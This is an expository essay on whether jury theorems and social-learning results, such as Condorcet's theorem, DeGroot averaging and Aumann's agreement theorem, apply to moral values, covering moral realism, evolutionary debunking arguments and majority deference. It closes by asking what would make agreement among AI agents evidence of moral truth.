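# Whether theorems about converging on the truth apply to values

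## What the theorems prove and what they assume

Jury theorems and social learning theorems give conditions under which a group that pools its members' judgments arrives at the correct answer even though no single member is reliable. Whether these theorems apply to values is an open question, so it is also an open question whether agreement among many AI agents would be evidence that they value the right things.

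Both families of theorems were first developed for questions of fact. A jury has to decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and a network of sensors has to estimate a quantity that no one sensor can measure well. In such cases a fact called the *world state*, written θ, makes one answer correct before anyone starts to deliberate. Each member of the group also has some evidence about the world state. A *private signal* is a piece of evidence that one agent receives and whose probability depends on the world state.

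### Majority voting

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. In it, an odd number of people, *n*, vote between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states Condorcet's two premises in modern form. The first is that every voter has the same probability *p* of voting for the correct alternative, called the voter's *competence*, and that *p* is greater than one half. The second is that the voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one was right gives no information about the others. Given these premises, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

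The limit comes from the law of large numbers. Under the two premises, the votes behave like independent tosses of the same biased coin, where heads is a correct vote and has probability *p*. The share of correct votes in a large group therefore settles near *p*, which is a majority because *p* is above one half.

For a group of a given size, Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give the exact probability. With $m=(n+1)/2$ as the smallest possible majority, it is

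$$P_n=\sum_{h=m}^{n}\binom{n}{h}\,p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}.$$

If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, which is barely better than guessing, the majority of three voters is right 57.5% of the time. With 101 voters the figure is about 84%, and with 601 it is above 99%.

The steady rise needs an argument of its own. Suppose two more voters join. They can change the verdict only if the existing group stood one vote apart and both newcomers side with the minority. When the correct side trails by one, the pair rescues it with probability $p^2$. When the correct side leads by one, the pair overturns it with probability $(1-p)^2$. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives a net gain of

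$$\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m}\,(2p-1),$$

which is positive whenever *p* exceeds one half.

The same expression is negative whenever *p* is below one half. Each added pair then makes the majority less reliable, and the probability of a correct verdict falls towards zero as the group grows. At a competence of 0.45, a group of 601 picks the wrong alternative more than 99% of the time. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, explain what this means for someone who sees only the votes. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40, Condorcet's premises imply that competence is either about 0.60 or about 0.40, but the observer cannot tell which from the count alone. To take the majority view as a sign of truth, the observer needs a separate reason to think that the voters are better than chance.

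The limit result does not require voters to be equally competent. Owen and colleagues proved that, as a group of independent voters grows, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 if average competence is above one half and to 0 if it is below. In small groups, the average can be an unreliable guide. Three voters with competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 have an average of 0.48, but their majority is right about 52% of the time. When competence is unequal, enlarging the group is also not guaranteed to help, because a newcomer may be much worse than the existing voters.

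Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the limit result to plurality voting over more than two options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In their version, a voter's chance of picking the correct option can be well under one half, as long as it is higher than the chance of picking any particular wrong one.

Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, for example, one juror's being right is evidence that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that the other jurors are right too. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, remove this link by holding the state of the world, θ, fixed. They assume *conditional independence*, meaning that given θ, whether one voter is right provides no further information about whether the others are. They also assume that competence is above one half whichever value θ takes. Condorcet's conclusion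 still follows. Votes can still be correlated through *common causes*, influences such as shared evidence that affect several judgments at once, and revising the independence premise to account for them tends to undermine the competence premise.

### Averaging opinions

Many groups never vote. Their members talk, adjust to one another and drift into a common view. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. In *DeGroot averaging*, each agent holds an opinion in the form of a number, perhaps a probability or an estimate, and at every step replaces it with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. The weights never change. If $x(t)$ lists everyone's opinions at step *t*, and the entry $w_{ij}$ of the matrix *W* is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, with each agent's weights summing to one, then

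$$x(t+1)=W\,x(t).$$

The opinions converge on a single value if the network meets two conditions. First, every agent must be able to influence every other, directly or through others. Second, the updates must not cycle, as they do when two agents keep swapping opinions forever. If at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the updates cannot cycle. The highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls, and under these two conditions the gap between them closes.

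Where they meet depends on a set of influence weights $s_1,\dots,s_n$, which sum to one and satisfy $sW=s$. A network of this kind has exactly one such set. If the opinions are averaged with these weights, the result is the same at every step, because $s\,x(t+1)=sW\,x(t)=s\,x(t)$. At the end everyone holds a single opinion, and the average of identical opinions is that opinion. The group therefore settles at

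$$s_1x_1(0)+s_2x_2(0)+\dots+s_nx_n(0),$$

a weighted average of the opinions it started with.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give an example with three agents. Agent 1 splits its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 listens only to agent 1, and agent 3 listens only to agent 2. The agents' influence weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so if they start with opinions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, they settle at 0.60. They would settle there whether the right answer was 0.60 or 0.10, and even if the question had no right answer. Golub and Jackson note that the same equation also describes people who adjust their behaviour, rather than their beliefs, to match the people around them.

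To get from a common opinion to a correct one, they add an assumption about the starting point. There is a true value μ, and each agent begins with

$$x_i(0)=\mu+e_i,$$

where the errors $e_i$ are independent across agents and average zero. An outside observer who could collect all the starting opinions of a large group would be able to estimate μ very closely. Their theorem gives the condition under which the group does the same for itself through averaging: the final opinion of every agent converges to μ as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero.

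If every error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the final opinion has variance $\sigma^2\sum s_i^2$. Because the weights $s_i$ sum to one, the sum of their squares is never larger than the largest weight, so the error shrinks to zero if the largest weight does. But if one agent keeps an influence of at least *c* as the group grows, that agent's error contributes at least $c^2\sigma^2$ to the variance, and adding more members cannot remove it.

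Influence can stay concentrated in networks that look harmless. Suppose that each ordinary agent gives half its attention to itself and half to one central agent, while the central agent listens equally to everyone, itself included. In a group of *n*, the central agent's influence is $n/(3n-2)$, which is 34% with a hundred agents and never drops below a third. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a growing society cannot reach the truth if a group of bounded size keeps a non-vanishing share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. They also find that the speed of consensus has no bearing on its accuracy.

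### Learning from a stream of signals

Agents in DeGroot averaging receive evidence only at the start, whereas agents in *non-Bayesian social learning* keep receiving it. Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues set out the standard model in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, before comparing it with the behaviour of language models. The agents face a finite list of hypotheses, one of which, θ\*, is the true world state. Agent *k*'s belief $\mu_k$ assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and its likelihood model $L_k(z\mid\theta)$ gives the probability of receiving signal *z* if θ is true. Each round has two steps.

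The agent begins with a private signal and applies Bayes' rule to it. It multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the signal under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\psi_k(\theta)=\frac{L_k(z_k\mid\theta)\,\mu_k(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}L_k(z_k\mid\theta')\,\mu_k(\theta')}.$$

Then it combines its updated belief with those of its neighbours, using a weighted geometric average and rescaling again:

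$$\mu_k^{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\propto\;\prod_{\ell}\psi_\ell(\theta)^{\,w_{k\ell}}.$$

Suppose an agent thinks hypotheses A and B are equally likely and receives a signal that is twice as probable under A. Its belief in A rises to 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. Its only neighbour gives A a probability of 1/5, or odds of 1 to 4. The agent then takes the geometric average of the two odds with equal weights, which is $\sqrt{2\times\tfrac14}\approx 0.71$, so its final belief in A for the round is about 0.41.

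This combining step makes the model non-Bayesian. A fully Bayesian agent would work out which evidence lay behind each neighbour's belief, to avoid counting any of it twice. That soon becomes too complicated to compute, as Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011) point out in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, but averaging is a workable rule of thumb.

The convergence theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. **Strong connectivity.** Information can pass from any agent to any other, and at least one agent keeps some weight on its own belief.
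2. **Finite divergence.** No single signal can settle the matter by being possible under one hypothesis and impossible under another.
3. **Identifiability.** For every false hypothesis, at least one agent receives signals whose probabilities differ from what they would be if that hypothesis were true.
4. **Positive initial beliefs.** No agent starts out giving any hypothesis on the list a probability of zero.

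If all four hold, then with probability one every agent's belief in θ\* tends to 1.

Identifiability carries most of the weight here. It has an exact form in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_k(\theta)=\sum_z L_k(z\mid\theta^*)\,\log\frac{L_k(z\mid\theta^*)}{L_k(z\mid\theta)}.$$

The divergence is zero if agent *k*'s signals have the same probabilities under θ as under the truth, and positive otherwise. It is also the average amount by which one signal raises the logarithm of the odds for θ\* against θ. Molavi and Jadbabaie give an example where each signal is heads or tails. Heads has probability 1/3 under the true hypothesis, 1/4 under one rival and 3/5 under another, which gives divergences of about 0.017 and 0.145. Starting from even odds, an agent on its own would typically need about 265 signals to reach odds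 of 100 to 1 against the closer rival, and about 32 against the more distant one. Any positive divergence, however small, is enough for the odds in favour of the truth to grow without limit.

It is also enough for one agent to have it. Written in logarithms, the two steps amount to DeGroot averaging of everyone's log-odds, with fresh evidence added each round. In the long run the group's log-odds for θ\* against θ therefore grow at a rate of

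$$s_1D_1(\theta)+s_2D_2(\theta)+\dots+s_nD_n(\theta)$$

per round, where the $s_i$ are the same influence weights as before. Strong connectivity makes every weight positive, so a single positive divergence makes the whole sum positive. An agent whose own signals could never rule θ out still learns that it is false, because the evidence reaches it through others. Two agents with complementary blind spots can each end up certain of a truth that neither could have found alone.

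If every term in that sum is zero, the agents never receive evidence for or against θ. Their log-odds between θ and θ\* then merely average out to a value that depends on their starting beliefs and influence. The agents still come to agree about how the two hypotheses compare, but what they agree on doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

Molavi and Jadbabaie studied an earlier version of the model, proposed by Jadbabaie, Alvaro Sandroni and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, which uses an ordinary average instead of a geometric one. They proved that, given connectivity and a modest condition on initial beliefs, identifiability is necessary and sufficient for learning. Their proof also allows different agents' signals to be correlated within a round, as long as they are independent across rounds. The result can hold for just a handful of agents if they keep receiving new evidence, whereas Condorcet's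 theorem needs many independent voters.

### Agreement results and accuracy results

Some theorems about groups make no reference to truth. The best known, from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), concerns two people who reason perfectly and start with the same prior probabilities but receive different information. Aumann proved that if their posteriors, or updated probabilities, for an event *A* are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

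For the proof, let *P* be the smallest set of possibilities such that it is common knowledge that the actual situation lies in *P*. Divide *P* into cells, one for each thing the first person might have learned. Because that person's posterior for *A* is common knowledge, it has the same value, $q_1$, in every cell, so the probability of *A* given *P* under the shared prior is also $q_1$. The same argument for the second person shows that this probability is $q_2$, so $q_1 = q_2$. The proof does not depend on whether *A* is true or whether the shared prior was any good.

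Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. After exchanging these numbers, both move to 1/2. If the coin actually lands heads nine times out of ten, they agree and have reasoned correctly, but their estimate is far from the truth.

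The theorem also requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior. Aumann gives an example in which both people know this, yet one has a posterior of 1/2 and the other 1/3, because one of them is unsure what the other knows. The theorem covers only differences that come from information, so it gives no reason for two people who start with different priors to converge.

Some of the theorems are *agreement results*, which prove that agents will come to hold the same view, whether or not it is true. Others are *accuracy results*, which prove that the view the group reaches is probably true, or certainly true in the limit.

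| Result | What it needs | What it delivers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot averaging | A connected network without cycling | One shared opinion | Agreement |
| Aumann's theorem | A shared prior, and posteriors that are common knowledge | Equal posteriors | Agreement |
| Condorcet's jury theorem | Independent voters with competence above one half | A majority that is almost surely correct | Accuracy |
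| DeGroot averaging from truth plus noise | Independent errors that average zero, and vanishing influence | A shared opinion close to the true value | Accuracy |
| Non-Bayesian social learning | The four assumptions, including identifiability | Belief in θ\* that tends to 1 | Accuracy |

Every accuracy result in the table assumes that there is a correct answer, and neither agreement result does. DeGroot averaging appears once under each heading, although the agents behave identically in both cases. The two rows differ only in where the starting opinions came from and how evenly influence is spread. Someone who only watched the agents' opinions converge during the conversation could not tell which row applied.

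*Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2018) distinguishes whether agents reach consensus from whether that consensus matches the state of the world. It cites a theorem by the economists Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv that if neighbours who observe each other's choices settle on different actions, they must eventually be indifferent between those actions. The paper classifies this as an agreement result because it does not establish whether the chosen action is a good one.

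A group can also agree on an error even when every member reasons correctly. In one example, a "royal family" of five agents all watch one another. Everyone else watches all five and one neighbour, and a single royal watches one commoner. Private signals are weak, so if all five royals happen to start out wrong, everyone else sensibly sets aside their own evidence and follows them. If each royal's signal has a 40% chance of being misleading, all five are misled about once in a hundred times. That risk is the same with a thousand onlookers as with a million.

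Mossel and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for networks in which any two agents either observe each other or don't observe each other at all. If the agents are guaranteed to agree on which action is best, then in a large group they almost certainly agree on the correct one. Of all these theorems, this one comes closest to supporting an inference from agreement to truth. That inference is sound only because the model assumes that there is a true state and that every agent receives a signal that depends on it, with the signals independent given that state.

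### What an application to values has to supply

Anyone who wants to use an accuracy result for values has to say what plays three parts in it.

One assumption of the theorems is that there is a true state of the world. For values, this means that something must make one answer about what to value correct and its rivals incorrect. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of a correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems, and they report the objection that in politics there is often no truth to track. In social learning models, the true state is fixed before the agents begin and does not change while they learn. It must also be among the hypotheses they consider, because agents cannot converge on an answer they have never entertained.

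The question must also be definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters could be judging which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. These two questions may have different correct answers. Until someone settles which one is at issue, there is no single θ for the votes to be right or wrong about.

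The signals have to depend on the world state. This requirement is explicit in social learning, where a signal that is equally likely under every hypothesis leaves beliefs unchanged. It is implicit in Condorcet's theorem, which has the premise that competence is better than chance in either state. A voter who chooses alternative A with probability *a*, whatever the truth is, has competence *a* when A is correct and $1-a$ when B is correct. These sum to one, so they cannot both exceed one half, and the voter fails the premise. A judgment about values therefore counts as evidence, in the sense these theorems use, only if the agent was more likely to make it in a world where it is correct than in one where it is not. This applies even to judgments the agent holds firmly or finds obvious.

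In a large group, each additional agent must contribute a signal of their own, because dependence on θ alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts chemists who each run a new experiment on the same liquid with people who each interpret one fixed body of evidence. More experiments can bring the chemists close to certainty, whereas the interpreters cannot get beyond what their shared evidence supports, however many of them there are.

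The remaining part is a *process-independent standard*, meaning a standard of correctness that does not depend on the group's size, how it deliberates or votes, or what it concludes. Without this condition the theorems are trivial. If "correct" means "what the majority chooses", the majority is correct with probability 1 at every group size, so adding voters cannot make it more accurate.

Judging a group's members by the group's own verdict also makes them look more competent than they are. If three people vote by tossing fair coins, each sides with the majority unless the other two both vote the opposite way, which happens a quarter of the time. By this measure, each has a competence of 75%, above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem, even though their votes contain no information about the right answer.

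## The view that values are facts which many minds can track

The most direct way to apply an accuracy result to values is to treat a moral fact as the world state. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or feels about them. If slavery is wrong in this sense, it was also wrong in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. Realism therefore provides a process-independent standard, but it leaves open whether anyone's judgments depend on the moral facts.

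Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann include this view as an option in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), a defence of democracy based on Condorcet's theorem. On their realist reading, facts about what is morally valuable make political value judgments true or false. They do not commit to realism, because they think accounts that tie correctness to what a community values would work equally well.

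Goodin and Spiekermann require only that a correct decision pick the best option on offer, since the best possible policy may never reach the agenda. They consider the competence condition modest too. People with no information or inclinations would vote at random, and anyone who has picked up something relevant should do slightly better. They find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than random.

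But random voting is the worst case only if nothing pushes voters towards the wrong answer. The philosopher David Estlund points out that a systematic prejudice such as racism can do this. Suppose a vote concerns equal rights for a minority, 60% of voters follow a prejudice against it, and the rest toss a coin. Average competence is then 20%, and a large electorate is almost certain to get the answer wrong. Goodin and Spiekermann reply that democracies give every adult a vote, and that a more diverse electorate dilutes prejudice. This helps if people have different prejudices, but not if most share the same one. Realists therefore need a positive reason to expect competence above one half, which requires a signal that depends on the moral facts.

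### What could serve as a moral signal

The most likely candidates for evidence about moral facts are intuitions about cases, first-hand experience of harm and benefit, and arguments that people notice. Each kind has to be private and depend on the moral fact, and each new agent has to add new evidence of that kind.

How beliefs could depend on a moral fact needs explaining, because many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. On this view, if cruelty for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible situation, so it makes little sense to ask what people would have believed if it were right. Mathematics raises the same difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians vote on a conjecture. Logic alone determines the right answer, but the mathematicians can still get it wrong. One way to understand their competence is to ask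 whether, across many conjectures, they accept the true ones more often than the false ones. Moral competence can be understood in the same way, across many moral questions.

An *intuition* is a state in which a moral claim seems true to someone before any reasoning. Each person has their own intuitions, but more people do not necessarily provide more evidence. Suppose a culture has the right view on 70% of moral questions, and each member's intuition matches the culture's view 90% of the time. Each member is then right 66% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If 101 voters with that competence were independent, their majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But a majority of this culture's members will almost always side with the culture, so it is right about 70% of the time, whether the culture has a hundred members or a hundred million. If nine such cultures formed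 their views independently and each cast one vote, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many independent sources the intuitions have, which may be far fewer than the number of people.

The example also illustrates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Given the culture's view, its members' votes are independent, but on questions the culture gets wrong, each member has only a 10% chance of being right.

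First-hand experience is a better source of new evidence. A patient who has undergone a treatment, or a worker who has lived under a rule, knows something that nobody else could have observed, so new people can bring new evidence. However, what they learn directly is an empirical fact, such as how much the treatment hurt. This bears on a moral question only if suffering counts against a treatment. Similarly, a farm animal's distress is equally likely whether or not its pain matters morally, so no number of observations of distress will favour one hypothesis over the other. Experience cannot establish that harm matters, but it can help a group that already cares about harm to find the least harmful policy.

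Once someone states an argument, everyone can consider it, and repeating it adds no further support. Larger groups still have an advantage because different people notice different arguments, but as a group grows, new members increasingly rediscover old ones. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and an argument for a moral conclusion normally has at least one moral premise. People can also use arguments to show that two convictions contradict each other, but not to show which one is false. They rely on intuition both to judge moral premises and to choose between contradictory convictions, so the realist's case depends heavily on whether intuitions respond to moral facts.

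### Convergence as evidence for moral facts

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues from history that some minds do track facts about values. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer 2016) describes a long movement towards liberal values, by which he means moral equality, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery over the past two centuries. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

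Huemer gives three reasons to think that this was not random drift. The changes concern many separate issues but fit a single moral outlook, they have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. He sees the same pattern in science. Early cultures had very different accounts of the Earth's origin, while astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree on one. If people have even a weak ability to recognise moral truths, their moral views should also converge eventually. Genetic change is far too slow to explain the trend, which includes changes as rapid as the decline in American racism in the 1960s, when racial segregation laws ended.

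His own explanation relies on reformers. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and can see slightly beyond its norms. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so they shift the norms a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. For example, the philosopher John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers extended it to atheists.

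In this explanation, a moral fact can make an event predictable without causing anything. Huemer reasons that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is unjust, people will probably come to regard it as unjust. Since people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, they will probably abolish slavery. He defends the idea that people can detect facts that have no effects by arguing that they know many mathematical facts, which have no effects either.

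Even if Huemer is right, his account gives little support to majority voting. On his view, majorities were wrong about slavery, torture and conquest for most of history, so a larger vote would have made the error more certain. The progress he describes is closer to social learning, where an entire network can discover the truth because one member receives informative signals. An early poll would then be a poor guide to the truth, and no one could tell from its results how early it was.

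Antirealists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think, have other explanations for the trend. Societies copied and pressured one another and negotiated shared declarations of rights. Many industrialised, which made wage labour a practical alternative to slavery. People also dislike inconsistency, so once one group had won a right, others could demand it on the same grounds. These processes would produce convergence whether or not liberal values were true. They also mean that the histories of some two hundred countries are far from two hundred independent observations.

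The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* that the predictable effects of rising wealth on values fit the record much better than slow moral learning does. Huemer had objected to one version of this idea, that security and comfort make individuals liberal, by pointing out that the aristocrats of the past were secure and comfortable but not liberal. This may not settle the matter, because Hanson's examples suggest that wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals within them. Rich people save more than poor people, for instance, but rich societies do not save more than poor ones. Hanson also doubts that values have converged. Even if they have changed, they may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago.

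The historical trend is evidence for realism only if it is more likely when there are moral facts that people can detect than when there are none. Trade, wealth and imitation would make the trend fairly likely even without such facts, so it favours realism only slightly.

### Disagreement between legislatures

If convergence counts in favour of realism, persistent disagreement should count against something. In 2021 the philosopher Christoph Schamberger used it to challenge the combination of moral realism and Condorcet's theorem. His argument has four steps:

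1. If moral realism is true, moral facts do not keep changing, and they do not differ from one country to another.
2. If the theorem's conditions also hold, legislatures with several hundred members almost always choose correctly. They should therefore agree with one another, and their decisions should be stable over time.
3. In fact, some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and majorities within a country often reverse themselves.
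4. So under moral realism, at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. Either legislators are on average no better than chance at identifying the correct option, or some other condition does not hold.

The predicted agreement is very strong. If twenty independent legislatures each had a 99% chance of choosing correctly, all twenty would choose correctly about 82% of the time.

A defender of the theorem could reply that democracies are young and still making moral progress, citing the spread of same-sex marriage. Schamberger accepts that example but sees little convergence on economic and social policy, where governments regularly undo their predecessors' work. He adds that convergence would not prove that democracies were right. Many have recently moved towards nationalism and tighter immigration rules, and he thinks most political philosophers would call this moral decline.

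Schamberger takes more seriously the reply that the right policy depends on local circumstances. Extra public spending could be right for a rich country with a stagnant economy and wrong for one deep in debt, even if the same moral principles apply to both. He agrees that circumstances matter, but doubts that they explain most of the policy differences between countries. Suppose the members of the British parliament and the United States Congress permanently swapped seats, after living in their new countries long enough to know them well. He expects the British politicians would spend more on health care and cut the military budget in the United States, while the Americans would do the opposite in Britain. Each country's policies would change even though its circumstances had not. He also notes that utilitarians, whose theory allows for local differences, rarely reach opposite conclusions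 about abortion or euthanasia in different countries.

Others might say that public acceptance is itself a moral reason to pass a law. Schamberger replies that this can justify small differences between countries but not opposite laws on euthanasia. If politicians follow public opinion just to win re-election, they are not voting for what they believe is morally correct, so the theorem does not apply to them.

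Schamberger's argument succeeds against the claim that real legislatures are nearly infallible about moral facts. It gives less reason to think that legislators are worse than chance. If every legislator had a competence of 0.45 and voted independently, large legislatures would almost always choose the wrong option, so they would still agree with one another. Large legislatures might instead disagree because competence is above one half in some countries and below it in others, or because members of the same legislature do not vote independently.

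A lack of independence alone can explain much of the disagreement. In the earlier example, each culture was right on 70% of questions and its members usually followed it. Two such cultures, independent of each other, would disagree on 42% of questions with two possible answers, although the average member of each is right 66% of the time. Real legislatures also have strong common causes, including party discipline and national political traditions. The seat-swapping example supports this explanation, because the politicians keep their outlook when they move. The disagreement that Schamberger describes counts most directly against conditional independence. It is compatible with moral realism, and even with average competence above one half, but it rules out treating several hundred votes in one parliament as several hundred separate pieces of evidence.

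### Whether evolution cut the link to moral truth

A more basic worry is that human moral judgments may share a common cause that has nothing to do with moral truth. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People almost everywhere think that they should protect their children, return favours and punish those who harm them. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Street suggests that people inherited simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than complete moral beliefs, and that these tendencies shaped the beliefs they later formed. She presents this history as informed speculation and her argument as conditional on the history being roughly right.

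Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral facts. If there is no relation, people could have true values only by luck, just as a boat steered by the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection would not solve this problem, because people can assess a value judgment only by relying on other value judgments, which the same pressures also shaped.

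Street argues that if realists accept a relation between evolution's influence on our values and the moral truths, they have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. She calls this the *tracking account*. Her alternative, the *adaptive link account*, is that certain value judgments spread because they led people to act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. Parents who believed they should care for their children did so, and more of those children survived. This explanation holds whether or not the belief was true.

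Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler and clearer than the tracking account, and explains more. It can explain why people commonly treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, since helping one's group often meant helping relatives or people likely to return the favour. If outsiders do not deserve worse treatment, as many people now believe, the tracking account cannot explain this tendency as the result of people recognising a moral truth.

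If Street is right, the probability of having a given evolved intuition doesn't depend on the moral facts, so in the social learning model the divergence of these intuitions is zero. A group could pool billions of these intuitions without getting any closer to the truth. Its members might still agree, because they share an evolutionary history.

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail and that it is more plausible than most philosophers have assumed. Others deny that realists need it. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, says the real challenge is to explain why people's beliefs about value correlate with independent truths. He offers an evolutionary explanation in which neither causes the other. He assumes that survival is good. Selection led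 people to value things that promote survival, and those things are good because survival is, so people's beliefs match the facts.

Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* gives a similar account based on pleasure and pain. Selection made people enjoy nourishing food, friendship and their children's welfare, and people came to believe that the things they enjoyed were good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, these beliefs are mostly true. In that case, selection made things good by making them pleasant, so it did not have to detect any moral facts. If pleasure is not usually good, Skarsaune argues, many of our value judgments are false, and admitting this does not weaken realism.

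This is a good answer to the charge that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were true, but it does less to show that agreement is evidence. Natural selection would have made people enjoy food and think it good even if pleasure had no value, so the fact that billions of people think pleasure is good cannot help to decide whether it is. Someone who already accepts that pleasure is good can use reports of pleasure to learn which particular things are good. On accounts of this kind, experience is therefore evidence about how to apply a basic value, but not about whether that value is correct.

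Huemer has a reply that could apply to the basic values themselves. He argues that people recognise some moral truths through the same general reasoning ability that they use in mathematics. Street had argued that an ability to grasp moral truths would be too specialised to arise as an accidental by-product of some unrelated ability, just as the human eye could not have arisen that way, but a general reasoning ability would not need to be specialised. Huemer also points out that liberal values often oppose the biases that evolution would predict, such as favouring one's own group, which suggests that something other than those biases produced them. But reasoning can work on moral questions only if it has some reliable moral starting points, and the comparison with mathematics does not show that people have them. Mathematics has proofs that anyone can check and physics has predictions that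 can fail, but ethics has no comparably independent test.

### When to defer to a majority

Even if moral judgments carry some information about moral facts, it is not obvious how an individual should respond to a majority. *When to Defer to Majority Testimony* (Pettit 2006) starts with a traffic accident. You clearly remember a car going through a red light, but most of the other bystanders say the light was green. They had an equally good view, are as intelligent and impartial as you, and made up their minds independently. Pettit cites Condorcet's theorem and thinks you should accept that the light was green, because it is more likely that you are wrong than that most of the others are.

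Pettit then asks you to suppose there is a fact about whether abortion is wrong. You believe it is gravely wrong, but most people you consider equally intelligent, informed and impartial disagree. The theorem may apply just as well here, yet most people feel that giving up your view because of a head count would be servile. Pettit thinks they are right, because a belief about abortion is tied to beliefs about persons, killing and responsibility, whereas you can change your mind about the traffic light without changing much else.

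If you change only the belief about abortion, it will clash with those other beliefs. If you adopt the majority view on every connected question, you may end up contradicting yourself. Suppose three people consider these claims:

| Person | A fetus is a person | Killing a person is always wrong | Both claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
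| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts each claim and denies that both are true. If you instead defer on one question and adjust your other beliefs to fit, your final position depends on which question you start with.

A higher threshold reduces the danger. Pettit shows that you can safely defer on the three claims above if you do so only when at least 70% of people disagree with you, but that a 60% threshold is not safe. The exact limit is two thirds. If a share *s* of the group accepts each of the first two claims, at most 2(1 − *s*) can deny that both are true, and this is smaller than *s* only if *s* is above 2/3. By the same reasoning, with *m* separate claims and the claim that all of them are true, the threshold has to be above *m*/(*m* + 1), which is about 91% for ten claims. A person's values include many more than ten connected claims,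 so a safe rule of deference would require near-unanimity.

Pettit's argument concerns people who must either accept or reject a claim, and he sets aside those who only become more or less confident in it. Someone who thinks in probabilities can treat the majority's view on abortion as evidence, adjust related beliefs at the same time and remain consistent. So moral agreement may still count as evidence. But the argument does show that separate votes on moral claims can add up to a position that no reasonable person would hold, which matters to anyone who wants to derive a set of values from a group's majority opinions. One remedy is to vote on some of the claims and derive the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best choice of which claims to vote on depends roughly on where people's competence lies. If they judge particular cases better than general principles,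 for example, the group should rely on its verdicts about cases.

### What would have to be true of AI agents

On this view, agreement among AI agents is evidence of moral truth only if the models' judgments depend in some way on moral facts. A model forms its judgments from the text and feedback it was trained on, the information it receives in use, and its own reasoning, so moral facts can affect its judgments only through these.

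The most obvious way for a model to learn about moral facts is from human writing. If human intuitions respond to moral facts, people's writings contain traces of that response, and a model could learn from them. It might even combine evidence from more cultures than any one person could know. But this depends on human intuitions tracking moral facts, which Street questions. If the intuitions carry no information about the facts, a model cannot extract any from records of them.

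Training feedback raises a problem similar to Street's. When people rate a model's answers, training strengthens the tendencies that earn high ratings, whether raters prefer an answer because it is morally correct or because it is familiar, polite or flattering. To count the model's moral judgments as evidence, one would need a reason to think that raters favour true moral claims over false ones.

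A model's own reasoning could uncover arguments or contradictions that people had missed, but it would still need true moral premises. Information from the model's use could include people's reports of how a policy helped or harmed them. These reports would be valuable evidence about the policy's consequences, but they would not establish which consequences matter.

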